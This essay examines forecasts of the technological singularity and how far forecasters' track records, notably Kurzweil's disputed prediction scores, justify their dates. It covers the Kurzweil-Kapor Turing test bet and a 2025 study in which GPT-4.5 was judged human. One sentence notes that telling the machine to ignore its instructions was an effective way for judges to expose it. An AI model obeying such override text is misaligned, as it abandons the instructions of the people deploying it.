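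They knew that population growth had already slowed, but in their view this supported the forecast, because real systems never reach infinity and friction rounds off the approach, as it does for a coin spinning to rest on a table. The slowdown began about 80 years before 2052, only 4 percent of the period they studied. This reasoning works for a coin because its physics is known, but for population it means that faster and slower growth both support the theory, so it is hard to say what could count against it. The predicted event is also vague. They expected a "change of regime", which might be a severe recession, a shift to an economy based on knowledge or the settlement of other planets, none of which requires superhuman intelligence.

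David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published in 2020, models world output instead of population, using estimates that go back about 12,000 years. In his model, growth tends to speed up as the economy gets larger, but random shocks raise or lower it at every moment. Repeated simulations therefore reach infinity at different dates, with a median of about 2047. This improves on a single fitted line because a few slow decades can be bad luck and need not refute the model. But the spread of dates reflects only the random shocks, not the possibility that the relation between size and growth has changed, as it did for population in the 1960s. Roodman noted that recent growth had been slower than one would expect from his model, and he did not take the infinity literally.

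### Dates from lists of milestones

In a 2018 article, *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run social change, fitted the same kind of curve to two lists of turning points. One list, which Kurzweil had used, runs from the formation of the galaxy to the discovery of the structure of DNA. The physicist Alexander Panov compiled the other, which starts with the origin of life. Korotayev used the gap between successive events to measure the pace of change and found that both lists fitted a hyperbola extremely well. The first curve reaches infinity in 2029 and the second in 2027. He thought development was more likely to begin slowing after that point than to explode.

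The main objection is that people choose the milestones, and they know recent history in much more detail than the distant past. Suppose that someone writing in 2000 lists events from 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years earlier. Each gap is a tenth of the one before it, so the events fit the curve perfectly. If the pattern continues, the remaining gaps add up to ten years, and the "singularity" falls in 2000 because that is when the author wrote the list.

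A list that Johansen and Sornette cite as support for their own date shows how this can happen. Laurent Nottale and two colleagues fitted shrinking intervals to 14 dates of economic crisis in Western civilization and got 2080, plus or minus 30 years. Their list has no crises between 6500 BC and 3000 BC, but four for Great Britain alone between 1775 and 1935. The fit was highly statistically significant, but a significance test can't correct for how the dates were selected. Using two lists by different people, as Korotayev did, offers some protection against one author's preferences, but less against a habit that both authors share.

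### Limits, and the curve Kurzweil preferred

Each of these curves has to bend before T. Critics of von Foerster pointed out that a population cannot double in less time than a pregnancy takes. His formula breaks that limit only in about May 2025, when it gives 120 billion people, so almost the whole forecast falls within the limit. Actual population growth slowed decades earlier, well before people ran out of food or space. Knowing that a limit exists is therefore little help in predicting when growth will slow, and the same applies to a curve for computing or research.

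Kurzweil rejected equations of this kind in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, partly because matter and energy appear to be finite. His preference for a double exponential also depended on how much people gain from a larger network. He attributes to Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, the rule that a network's value grows with the square of the number of users, so each user's benefit doubles when the network doubles. Applied to knowledge, this rule gives the square law again. Kurzweil thought it overstated the effect and made each user's benefit proportional to the logarithm of the network's size. When a network grows from one million users to two million, each user's benefit rises by only about 5 percent. With this weaker feedback, growth still accelerates but never reaches infinity.

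## How accurate have their earlier predictions been?

Only Kurzweil has published enough dated predictions for anyone to calculate a success rate. The calculated rates range from 94 percent, in a tally he made himself, to 7 percent. Much of the difference comes from the scoring rules, since most of the scorers assessed predictions from the same book. Vinge named a few signs of progress but gave no dates for them, and McKenna's prediction for 2012 did not come true.

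### Kurzweil's own scores

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In January 2010, the blogger Michael Anissimov suggested that seven of the predictions for 2009 seemed to be wrong. Kurzweil replied that it was unfair to single out seven when he had made 108, and gave a tally for all of them, which appears in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010). That October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) reviewed the predictions one by one, now counting 147 in the same book.

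| Kurzweil's verdict | First tally | October 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct | 89 | 115 |
| Essentially correct (due to come true within a few years) | 13 | 12 |
| Partially correct | 3 | 17 |
| Wrong | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 108 | 147 |
| Share entirely or essentially correct | 94 percent | 86 percent |

His supporters usually quote the 86 percent. Without the "essentially correct" group, it falls to 78 percent.

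Some of Kurzweil's predictions were clearly correct. He predicted that people would mainly use portable computers, and laptops began to outsell desktops worldwide in 2008. In an earlier book, he had expected a computer to beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997.

John Rennie, a former editor of Scientific American, argued in the IEEE Spectrum article that Kurzweil's clearest successes were often unoriginal and that many of his other predictions had too many loopholes to test. In February 2005, for example, Kurzweil told an audience that computers would "disappear" by 2010, because they would be embedded in clothing and surroundings and would write images directly onto the retina. This was false if taken literally. If he only meant that phones and other small devices would take over much of what computers did, it was nearly true when he spoke, since smartphones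 and pocket computers were already on sale.

Rennie made a similar point about Kurzweil's best-known success, his forecast in 1990 that ordinary people would use computer networks for information and shopping. The French were already doing this in 1987, on almost three million terminals connected to the telephone system. Kurzweil was right, but a correct prediction is less impressive if many other people expected the same thing.

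### Scores by other people

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, was dissatisfied with the ratings he found online and organised his own. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), he divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited volunteers from internet forums. Nine took part. Each received the statements in a random order and rated as many as they liked on a five-point scale: true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false.

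In his instructions to the volunteers, Armstrong gave Kurzweil two extra years, until 2011, and did not penalise obvious predictions. But he told them not to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt when the wording was ambiguous, and to ask whether someone who believed the prediction in 1999 could have profited from it.

The volunteers made 531 judgements, of which 42 percent were true or weakly true and 46 percent were false or weakly false. They could not decide about the rest. A second group, from a website that awards points for voluntary work, put 30 percent on the true side and 57 percent on the false side. Neither result is precise. The first group made only about three judgements per statement, and one person supplied 172 of the 531. The second group could choose which statements to rate, and most statements got only one rating. Still, both are far below 86 percent. Armstrong concluded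 that Kurzweil was "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. He had 105 statements and 34 volunteers, 24 of whom rated every statement, which gave 3,078 judgements. The volunteers rated statements true in 12 percent of these judgements, weakly true in 12 percent, undecided in 10 percent, weakly false in 15 percent and false in just over half. Kurzweil made both sets of predictions in the same book, and the share rated true or weakly true fell from 42 percent for predictions ten years ahead to 24 percent for predictions twenty years ahead.

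Five of the statements, all about virtual reality, were judged false by everyone who rated them. Kurzweil had expected phone calls with three-dimensional images and a fully convincing artificial sense of touch. The highest-rated statement was that the human underclass would still be an issue. The second-highest, which was much harder to foresee in 1999, was that people would protect their privacy with very strong encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did.

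These percentages are shares of judgements, not of predictions. If the ratings for each statement are averaged and rounded to the nearest point on the scale, only 3 of the 105 statements count as true and 32 as false. Most fall in between, partly because the volunteers disagreed. A critic could therefore use the same data to report a success rate of 3 percent instead of 24.

The 7 percent figure comes from a software engineer who reviewed the records of well-known futurists in 2022. He used Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions, left out any too vague to judge and counted near misses as misses. In his view, Kurzweil went wrong by expecting accelerating growth in almost every field and overstating the evidence to fit.

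In 2001, Kurzweil wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, and that within ten years they would gain more than a year every year. The actual gain was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2024, according to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Kurzweil was predicting that careful people would gain a full year each year by 2029. In 2009, he also claimed that technology would be able to restore him to a biological age of forty by 2024, which did not happen.

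### Why the scores differ so much

Many of Kurzweil's predictions contain several claims. For example, he predicted that by 2009 personal computers would come in many sizes and shapes and commonly be embedded in clothing and in jewellery such as rings and earrings. Kurzweil marked this as correct, and as evidence he mentioned music players that people wore on their sleeves, computers in hearing aids and a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets.

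A stricter scorer might divide the prediction into three statements. Computers did come in many sizes and shapes, so the first is true. But a phone in a pocket is not embedded in the clothing, and very few people wore computers in rings or earrings, so the other two are false. The prediction scores one out of three, or zero out of one if the whole sentence must be right. Ten predictions like this would give Kurzweil a success rate of 33 percent if scored by statement, zero if scored by whole sentence, and 100 percent by his own verdict. One reader who required every part of a prediction to be right scored him at 10 to 20 percent, whereas Armstrong had scored him at more than half.

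Dividing a prediction can also give credit for an easy part. Kurzweil expected "intelligent roads" to be in use by 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, while most local roads remained conventional. Armstrong listed this as two statements. One volunteer, commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil*, reported marking the first false and the second true, which gave Kurzweil half the credit even though the interesting part had failed. But if three statements depend on a fourth that turns out to be false, a scorer who separates them counts four failures instead of one.

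Vague wording leaves even more room for disagreement. Kurzweil predicted that three-dimensional chips would be "commonly used" by 2009. He defended this by citing image sensors and tiny mechanical devices, most of which did use such chips. IEEE Spectrum called three-dimensional chips a niche product and cited a forecast that even in 2015 they would make up only about 6 percent of the semiconductor market outside memory. Kurzweil also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies, and he rated this prediction "essentially correct". He got close to a dozen by counting the processors in a phone, a camera, a headset and a printer on a nearby desk, and added that multi-core processors would soon raise the number.

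Kurzweil also gives himself credit for predictions that come true late. He had expected the top supercomputer to perform 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009. In 2010, IBM was building a machine of that speed for 2012, so Kurzweil considered himself only a few years off, while a critic called the prediction "wildly, laughably wrong". The fastest computer in late 2010 had only about an eighth of the predicted speed, which is three doublings short. Both were describing the same error, because Kurzweil's own trend implied roughly one doubling a year, so a prediction that was a few years off in date was far off in speed.

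He argues that his critics usually expect his predictions to come true decades or centuries late, or never, so a prediction that is a few years out still supports his view of the future. This argument is reasonable in a dispute about whether a technology is possible, but much less useful in one about dates.

The score also depends on which predictions are counted. Kurzweil complained that one commentator had listed three accurate predictions and five false ones while ignoring almost all the rest. His complaint is fair, because a critic who looks for failures will find a higher share of them. But a complete list can also mislead, because many of the predictions depend on one another. A forecaster who correctly expects computers to become smaller and cheaper may be right about laptops, phones, music players and cameras, which would count as four successes even though they all come from one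 judgement about hardware.

Several of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were about talking to computers, and these look more accurate now than they did then. In January 2020, a reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* observed that speech recognition, live captions and translation apps had become good enough only in the previous few years. He thought Kurzweil had generally done better on software than on hardware and biology. Language models have since made conversation with a computer ordinary. Someone rating the 2019 predictions today would probably mark more of them true, but would be crediting technology that arrived several years late.

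Some of Kurzweil's defenders have suggested that his predictions for 2009 had mostly come true by 2019. This single ten-year delay fits two explanations. He may always be about ten years early, in which case his predictions for 2019 should look right by 2029. Or everything may take twice as long as he expects, so those twenty-year predictions would take forty years and come true around 2039.

### The bet on the Turing test

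Kurzweil's bet with Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, avoids most of these disputes because the two men agreed on the rules in advance. Kapor bet that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. They put up $20,000 in 2002, and the money will go to a charity of the winner's choice. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

The test has three judges, three human participants and one computer, as set out by Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*. Each judge exchanges text messages with each of the four candidates for two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all. The judges must not know the human participants, and all the candidates may invent a life story. To pass, the computer has to meet two conditions:

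- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- Each judge ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people.

The second condition is demanding, because even a computer that the judges could not tell from a person at all would finish in the top two of four only half the time, assuming no ties. A session consists of at least three such trials, but the general rules do not specify how many the computer has to pass. That number could decide a close result, and a committee would presumably have to settle it. Kurzweil and Kapor each sit on the committee or choose someone to sit for them, and those two members choose a third.

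In 2014, the organisers of one competition claimed that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old boy, had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil was not impressed and published a transcript to show the chatbot's weaknesses. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of doubtful claims before a machine really passed.

Jones and Bergen (2025) reported much stronger results in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They recruited 126 students and 158 people from an online research platform. In each round, a judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which was the person. They analyzed 1,023 rounds.

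| Machine | Share of rounds in which the judge chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a particular character | 73 percent |
| LLaMa-3.1, told to play the same character | 56 percent |
| LLaMa-3.1, without the character | 38 percent |
| GPT-4.5, without the character | 36 percent |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23 percent |
| GPT-4o, without the character | 21 percent |

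The character was a shy young person who used slang and knew a lot about internet culture. With these instructions, GPT-4.5 convinced the judges more often than the real people did. ELIZA's low score shows that the judges were not simply guessing.

If the bet's judges were also fooled 73 percent of the time, independently of one another, at least two of the three would be fooled in about 82 percent of trials. If they were fooled 36 percent of the time, that figure would be about 30 percent. Neither rate is likely to carry over to the bet, whose judges have two hours with each candidate. The judges in the experiment had five minutes for both and typically exchanged eight messages. Most of them made small talk, and only 12 percent of the rounds included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. Few judges tried the most successful methods, which were saying something strange or telling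 the machine to ignore its instructions, but a judge with two hours could try them many times. Jones and Bergen suggested that longer tests and expert judges might be more demanding.

The experiment therefore does not settle the bet, but it makes a win for Kurzweil more plausible than it seemed in 2002. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus, answering a question written by Barnett (2020), gave an 85 percent chance that a computer would pass the bet's version of the test by the bet's deadline. On a related question, about a long test with well-informed judges who try to expose the machine, their median date was May 2029, which implies only slightly more than an even chance by the end of that year. The gap between the two forecasts suggests that the rules of the test matter a great deal.

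In a film Kurzweil made about the singularity, an artificial character called Ramona fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kurzweil accepts that Kapor would win their bet if this happened, but says his own prediction would still be "essentially correct".

### What Vinge and McKenna left to score

Vinge's interval lasts until 2030, so his main forecast is not yet due. His 1993 essay also predicts that, as the singularity approaches, automation will replace higher and higher levels of work and new ideas will spread more quickly. Language models now write software and draft reports, which fits the first prediction. But Vinge gave no dates or amounts for either, and he was partly describing a trend that had already begun, since he pointed to programs that did algebra and helped engineers with design. Rennie's complaint about Kurzweil applies here too, since it is hard to give much credit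 for predicting that an existing trend will continue.

Vinge also proposed that chess tournaments admit teams of people and computers, to see whether a team could outplay either alone. The world champion Garry Kasparov played a match of this kind in 1998, but Vinge had offered the idea as a research project, so it does not count as a successful prediction. He also expected hardware to level off if there were to be no singularity. That is easier to check, but continued improvement in hardware does not show that a singularity is coming.

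McKenna's record is even shorter. His 2012 prediction failed, which leaves him with none correct out of one, or none out of three if his early attempts for 1971 and 1973 count. The matches he claimed between the timewave and history cannot count as successful predictions, because he already knew what had happened when he looked for them. The curve also showed smaller rises and falls for the years before 2012, which in principle could have been checked. But without a measure of novelty, nobody could have said whether those predictions had failed.

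## Why does a record of past predictions say little about which date is right?

A forecaster's record of past predictions supports his date for the singularity only if a method that works for the singularity would be more likely to produce that record than one that doesn't. Kurzweil's successful predictions about computers and phones barely meet this condition, and Vinge has almost no record to compare with Kurzweil's. McKenna's date was wrong whatever his record, because 2012 passed without a singularity.

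### Success on other questions

In 1999 Kurzweil correctly predicted that people would mainly use portable computers. That required judging how quickly components would shrink and whether people would want the result. To date the singularity, he also had to judge how much computing power a superhuman mind needs, how soon programmers could make use of that power, and how long it would take, once AI reached human level, for progress to outrun unaided people. The success of laptops does not test these last three judgements.

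People easily overlook how little a forecaster's record shows about a date because of the halo effect, the tendency to assume that someone who is good at one thing is good at others. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, suggest imagining that a prediction came from someone else, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury or the investor Warren Buffett. If it then seems less convincing, it was convincing partly because of the forecaster's reputation. They accept Kurzweil as an expert on AI but not on evolution or cosmology, which he also tried to explain with his laws of accelerating change.

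Even a good record of predicting the quantity in question can mislead. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), von Foerster's population formula gave better forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections. Someone choosing by track record in 1985 might therefore have preferred his formula, which predicted an infinite population in 2026, even though population growth had already stopped accelerating.

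No predicted date for the singularity has yet proved right. Vinge's interval is still open, and Kurzweil's 2045 is almost two decades away. Armstrong and his co-authors observe that predictions about human-level AI concern a machine nobody has built, so forecasters have had little chance to test their ideas and correct them. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but someone who dated the singularity in 1993 may wait decades to find out whether they were right.

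### How much should a record change a belief?

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over its rival. It is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. A ratio of 1 means the evidence favours neither hypothesis.

Suppose a method counts as reliable if it dates the singularity to within two years, and a reader initially gives Kurzweil's method a 10 percent chance of being reliable. Suppose also that a forecaster has a 60 percent chance of a record like his with a reliable method and a 40 percent chance with an unreliable one. Among 1,000 such forecasters, 100 would have a reliable method, and 60 of them would have such a record. Of the other 900, 360 would also have such a record. A forecaster with this record therefore has a 60 in 420 chance, or about 14 percent, of having a reliable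 method.

The likelihood ratio here is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 9 by it gives 1 to 6. These probabilities are only illustrative, but the second should be fairly high because a person who understood the electronics industry and knew nothing about superhuman minds could have made many of Kurzweil's correct predictions. To raise the chance from 10 percent to 50 percent, the record would have to be nine times as probable with a reliable method as without one.

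The scoring dispute can determine whether Kurzweil's record raises or lowers the chance that his method is reliable. A reader who relies on the low scores for his 2019 predictions might put the probability of that record at 0.3 if the method is reliable and 0.5 if it is not. The chance that the method is reliable then falls from 10 percent to about 6 percent.

Kurzweil's record also has little effect on the probability of his date. Suppose that, without his forecast, the reader would give a 10 percent chance to a singularity between 2043 and 2047. A 10 percent chance that his method is reliable raises this to 10 + (90 × 0.1) = 19 percent. Taking his record into account raises the chance that his method is reliable to 14 percent, which brings the chance of a singularity in those years to about 23 percent. The record therefore adds about four points.

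If the method is unreliable, the reader goes back to the original 10 percent. A bad record doesn't make 2045 less likely than it was before Kurzweil named it, or make 2030 more likely. A forecaster's past errors could support a different date only if they ran in a predictable direction, such as always being ten years early.

### Predictions that stand or fall together

Most of Kurzweil's predictions depend on computing power getting cheaper, so many of them come true or fail together. This makes a long list of them weaker evidence than it looks.

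Medical researchers face the same problem when they take several cells from one animal, because those cells tend to behave alike. *Hierarchical statistical techniques are necessary to draw reliable conclusions*, a paper on heart cells, gives a correction. For n observations from one source, it becomes

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between observations. If ρ is 0, the observations are independent and all of them count. If ρ is 1, they are all the same and count as one. In the paper's example, 20 cells from each of 10 rats, with a correlation of 0.5 within each rat, are worth about 19 independent cells instead of 200.

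Armstrong's volunteers rated 105 of Kurzweil's statements about 2019. With a correlation of 0.2, the formula gives 105/21.8, or about 5 independent tests.

| Correlation between predictions | Independent tests in 105 predictions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 105 |
| 0.01 | 51 |
| 0.05 | 17 |
| 0.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 |

Nobody has measured the correlation between Kurzweil's predictions, so the 0.2 is an assumption, and the formula simplifies by using the same correlation for every pair. But even a very small correlation has a large effect on a long list. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* shows this for medical trials that assign whole groups of people to a treatment. With a correlation of 0.01 and 1,000 people in each group, the standard error, a measure of uncertainty, is about 3.3 times as large as it would be for independent observations.

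More predictions of the same kind would hardly help. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so with a correlation ρ of 0.2, even a million predictions would give no more information than five independent ones. For a success rate of 50 percent, the usual margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 105 independent predictions but about 45 points with five, which is too wide to distinguish a very good forecaster from a poor one.

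Correlated questions can also put the wrong forecaster at the top of a ranking. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes this problem in tests of AI systems. Suppose many of the questions depend on who wins an election. A careful forecaster considers both results and gives moderate probabilities, while a reckless one assumes that a particular party will win and answers every question accordingly. If that party wins, the reckless forecaster may come first without having better judgement. The paper recommends testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that one lucky assumption cannot decide the whole ranking.

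### Lucky hits

Suppose that 1,000 people each pick a random year from 2000 to 2100 for the singularity. About ten people will pick any given year. If the singularity happens in one of those years, about ten people will have named the exact year in advance, even though all of them were guessing.

Now suppose that one more person joins them who really does know the date. After the event, about eleven people will have predicted it correctly, so each of them has about a 9 percent chance of being the one who knew, up from about 0.1 percent before the event. A correct date is therefore evidence of skill, but in a crowd this large luck is still the more likely explanation. The evidence would be stronger if people had picked out the forecaster beforehand, because one chosen person is much less likely to be right by luck than someone in a crowd of a thousand is.

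A wide range is easier to hit than a single year. Vinge's interval covers 26 of the 101 years, so an event in a random one of those years would have about a one in four chance of falling inside it.

Selection also affects the examples people use in arguments about track records, as Scott Alexander discussed on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Suppose someone argues that Russia will win a war because it has good tanks. If a hundred things matter in a war and this person was looking for Russian advantages, the tanks only show that Russia is ahead in at least one of them, which everyone could have guessed. The same fact would be slightly more informative if the person had picked tanks at random from the hundred. In the same way, a supporter of Kurzweil can always find a prediction of his that came true, and a critic one that failed.

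Selection also affects which forecasters get scored. Many futurists of the last century built their predictions around a favourite technology, such as nuclear power or space travel. Computing was the one that took off, so a forecaster who had chosen it was more likely to stay famous and have his predictions scored decades later.

### Failed dates and pending dates

We can rule out McKenna's 2012 directly, because none of the events he mentioned took place on the day he gave. The date would be wrong even if all his earlier predictions had come true. A track record, however poor, can't rule out a future date in this way.

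Until the singularity happens, every predicted date that passes will be wrong, whether the event is ten years away, a thousand years away or never going to happen. The failure rate of past predictions would be 100 percent in each case, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The useful evidence is that the singularity hasn't happened yet, and the number of people who guessed too early adds nothing to that.

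In Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Alexander describes a doctor who warns a patient that nobody knows whether 100 milligrams of an experimental drug is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor gives the same warning about 250 and then 500 milligrams, and the patient is fine both times. The patient then decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. The earlier warnings were reasonable because the doctor had only said that each dose might be dangerous, and some dose was bound to be dangerous.

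How much trust a forecaster should lose depends on how confident the prediction was. Suppose a reader thinks two forecasters are equally likely to be right. The first gives an event a 2 percent chance on each of three occasions, and the second gives it no chance. If the event never happens, the reader's probability that the first forecaster is right falls only from 50 to 48.5 percent. If the first forecaster had instead given a 90 percent chance on a single occasion and been wrong, it would fall to about 9 percent. By this standard, a miss should reduce trust in Kurzweil, who stated 2045 flatly, more than it would for a cautious forecaster.

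Alexander recognises that the comparison with the drug has a limit. Every drug is poisonous at some dose, and the danger rises with the dose. But if someone warned before every election that the winners would abolish democracy, the warning would not become more likely to come true each time. The singularity falls between these two cases. Computers keep improving, but Vinge allowed that the event might never happen, so each year without it should slightly increase the chance of a late date or none.

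This matters most for Vinge's interval, because most of it has passed. Suppose someone in 2004 gave an 80 percent chance to a singularity between 2005 and 2030, spread evenly over the 26 years, and 20 percent to a later date or none. If it has not happened by the end of 2026, the four remaining years hold about 12 percentage points (80 × 4/26), against 20 for the alternative, so the chance that Vinge is right has fallen to 12/32, or about 38 percent. An even spread is probably unfair to him, since his argument about hardware and the recent progress of AI both favour the later years. But any spread would lose whatever probability it gave to the years before 2027.

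A forecast date can also lose its support before it arrives, as von Foerster's did when population fell behind his curve. The slow fall in computing prices since 2005 has similarly weakened Kurzweil's original calculation of 2045. In both cases the evidence concerns the forecast's premises, not the forecaster's other predictions.

### When is it fair to pool dates?

Sceptics sometimes group the singularity with every prophecy of a new world, including religious ones. None of those prophecies has come true, so the base rate (the share of similar cases that succeeded) is zero. A supporter can group it with major changes that followed new technology, such as the Industrial Revolution, and get a much higher base rate. Each side's answer therefore depends largely on which group it chooses.

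Base rates work well when the new case resembles the old ones about as closely as they resemble one another. Someone planning a kitchen renovation can learn a lot about how long it will take from twenty earlier renovations, but there has been no earlier singularity to learn from.

A more useful test is whether the mistake behind a failed date also affects a date that is still to come. McKenna's date depended on the bombing of Hiroshima and the end of a Maya cycle. Neither Vinge nor Kurzweil relied on either, so his failure should hardly change anyone's view of 2030 or 2045. Moravec's 1978 claim that machines might match people by the next decade is much more relevant, because Vinge and Kurzweil also compared computers with the brain, although they allowed more time. It is fair to count Moravec's failure against them, but only for the assumptions they share with him.

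Kurzweil's two dates are even more closely connected. His route to 2045 begins with human-level AI in 2029, so if machines are still far from that level in 2029, the later forecast will have lost its starting point. A correct 2029 forecast would strengthen the case for 2045 much less than a failed one would weaken it, because the later date also depends on what happens in the following sixteen years.

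The largest test of pooling predictions is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), which covers 95 predictions of a date for human-level AI made since 1950, 15 of which had already failed. Of the 95, 34 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The failed predictions had similar waiting times, so Armstrong and Sotala suspected that recent forecasters were making the same mistakes as earlier ones.

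This is a reasonable warning, though the similarity is weaker evidence than it looks. A prediction made in 1990 could have failed by 2012 only if its date was less than 22 years ahead, so the failed group contains too few long-range predictions, whatever habits the forecasters had. The warning also applies more to Vinge's dates than to Kurzweil's. The middle of Vinge's interval was 24 years ahead when he wrote, which is typical of the collection, while Kurzweil's 2045 was forty years ahead.

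Armstrong and Sotala also reported that predictions by experts looked just like those by non-experts, which would have supported pooling everyone's predictions. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* attributes that result to a spreadsheet error, and both men agreed. The column they had used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, and people such as Kurzweil, Moravec and Good appeared in both groups.

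Armstrong sorted the predictions by the forecaster's occupation. Of the predictions by researchers who worked on human-level AI, 54 percent gave a date 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 percent for other AI researchers and 47 percent for futurists. The data are sparse, but the differences are large enough to cast doubt on using a single base rate for all forecasters.

### What track records are good for

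A record of past predictions is most useful for exposing overconfidence. Kurzweil scored his own predictions far more generously than independent volunteers did, which Armstrong and his co-authors took as a sign that he makes poor use of feedback. They thought the volunteers' results supported his model of exponential progress in computing, but advised readers to give more weight to the model than to his judgement. Following that advice means treating 2045 as the middle of a much wider range.

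A record can also test a method that several forecasts share. Vinge and Kurzweil both extended a hardware trend, and decades of data show how well such trends hold up. Armstrong and Sotala call this kind of progress "grind", because it comes from steady work by many engineers and is fairly predictable. They contrast it with progress that needs a new insight, such as the proof of a famous conjecture. Mathematicians rarely predict when such a proof will come, because they cannot tell how many ideas are missing. A good record of predicting hardware progress doesn't show whether superhuman intelligence requires only grind.

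A better record is also a sensible reason to prefer one of two forecasters when a reader knows nothing else about them. A likelihood ratio of 1.5 changes even odds to 60 percent against 40. But Vinge and Kurzweil published their reasoning, and examining it is more informative than a ratio of 1.5.

Past achievement has also been a poor guide in AI. In 1955, a group that included Marvin Minsky and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proposed a summer project at Dartmouth College. The organisers had a strong record of turning complicated problems into working models and machines, and they expected ten people to make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language.

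Ten years later, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI research with alchemy. He had no background in the field, but he correctly predicted that its early successes would be followed by unexpected difficulties, and he explained why ambiguous language would be hard for computers. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the Dartmouth group should have been more reliable than Dreyfus by every reasonable measure, but that Dreyfus turned out to be more reliable.

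Dreyfus also suggested, wrongly, that digital computers might be near their limit. Language models now run on them and handle ambiguous sentences well. Someone comparing the two sides might have preferred Dreyfus in 1985 but the optimists today.

### What would a strong record look like?

Armstrong and colleagues reproduce a list of conditions in which experts tend to perform well, including when a task repeats, when they get feedback and when they can break the problem into parts. A track record would be strong evidence about a singularity date only if the forecaster had made many predictions about similar events over similar lengths of time, the wording left little room for argument, and someone else had scored them.

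The table shows how much such a record could change a reader's estimate of whether a method is reliable. It assumes that a reliable method gets 70 percent of its predictions right and an unreliable one gets 50 percent, that the predictions are independent, and that the reader again starts by giving the method a 10 percent chance of being reliable.

| Independent predictions | Correct | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the method is reliable |
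|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1.0 | 10 percent |
| 5 | 4 | 2.3 | 20 percent |
| 20 | 14 | 5.2 | 37 percent |
| 50 | 35 | 61 | 87 percent |
| 100 | 70 | 3,745 | 99.8 percent |

In the row with 20 predictions, each of the 14 correct ones multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.5 and each of the 6 wrong ones by 0.3/0.5, so the likelihood ratio is 1.4¹⁴ × 0.6⁶, or about 5.2. A hundred independent predictions would almost settle whether the method works. But at a correlation of 0.2, Kurzweil's 105 predictions provide only about as much evidence as five independent ones. With five, three correct predictions would leave the starting chance almost unchanged, while four would roughly double it.

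Nobody has a record like the one in the bottom row for forecasts made as far ahead as Kurzweil's. He published the 2045 date forty years in advance, so a comparable record would require dozens of unrelated predictions about major changes in the 2020s, all made by the mid-1980s.

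## Does forecasting skill carry over to distant dates?

Some people forecast better than others year after year, but the evidence for this comes mostly from questions that resolve within months. Over 25 years, specialists kept an advantage in predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but had none in predicting changes to national borders. In a more recent tournament, the people with the best short-term accuracy had views about the rest of the century similar to those of other participants.

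### Skill that lasts from year to year

The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers helped lead the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers gave probabilities for events such as elections and military clashes, and revised them as news came in. After each year, the project named the most accurate 2 percent superforecasters. Most of them stayed well above average the next year on new questions, which luck alone would not explain.

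This is good evidence of lasting skill, but only at short-range forecasting. According to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a 2019 review by Luke Muehlhauser, most of the project's forecasts covered events one to six months ahead. A forecaster could therefore stay near the top for four years without forecasting anything about the following decade.

Superforecasters have also done well over most of a year. In February 2023 they made better forecasts than Financial Times readers on eight of the nine questions that resolved at the end of that year. If the two groups were equally good and the questions were independent, the superforecasters would do better on eight or more questions only about 2 percent of the time.

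Someone forecasting a few months ahead can start from opinion polls, existing treaties or current prices and judge how much they are likely to change. Over forty years, almost any of these can change completely.

### Forecasts over 25 years

Tetlock had asked some much longer-range questions in 1988 and 1997, as a small part of an earlier project. All the forecasts for up to 25 years ahead had come due by 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored them in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. The participants had estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Tetlock chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success.

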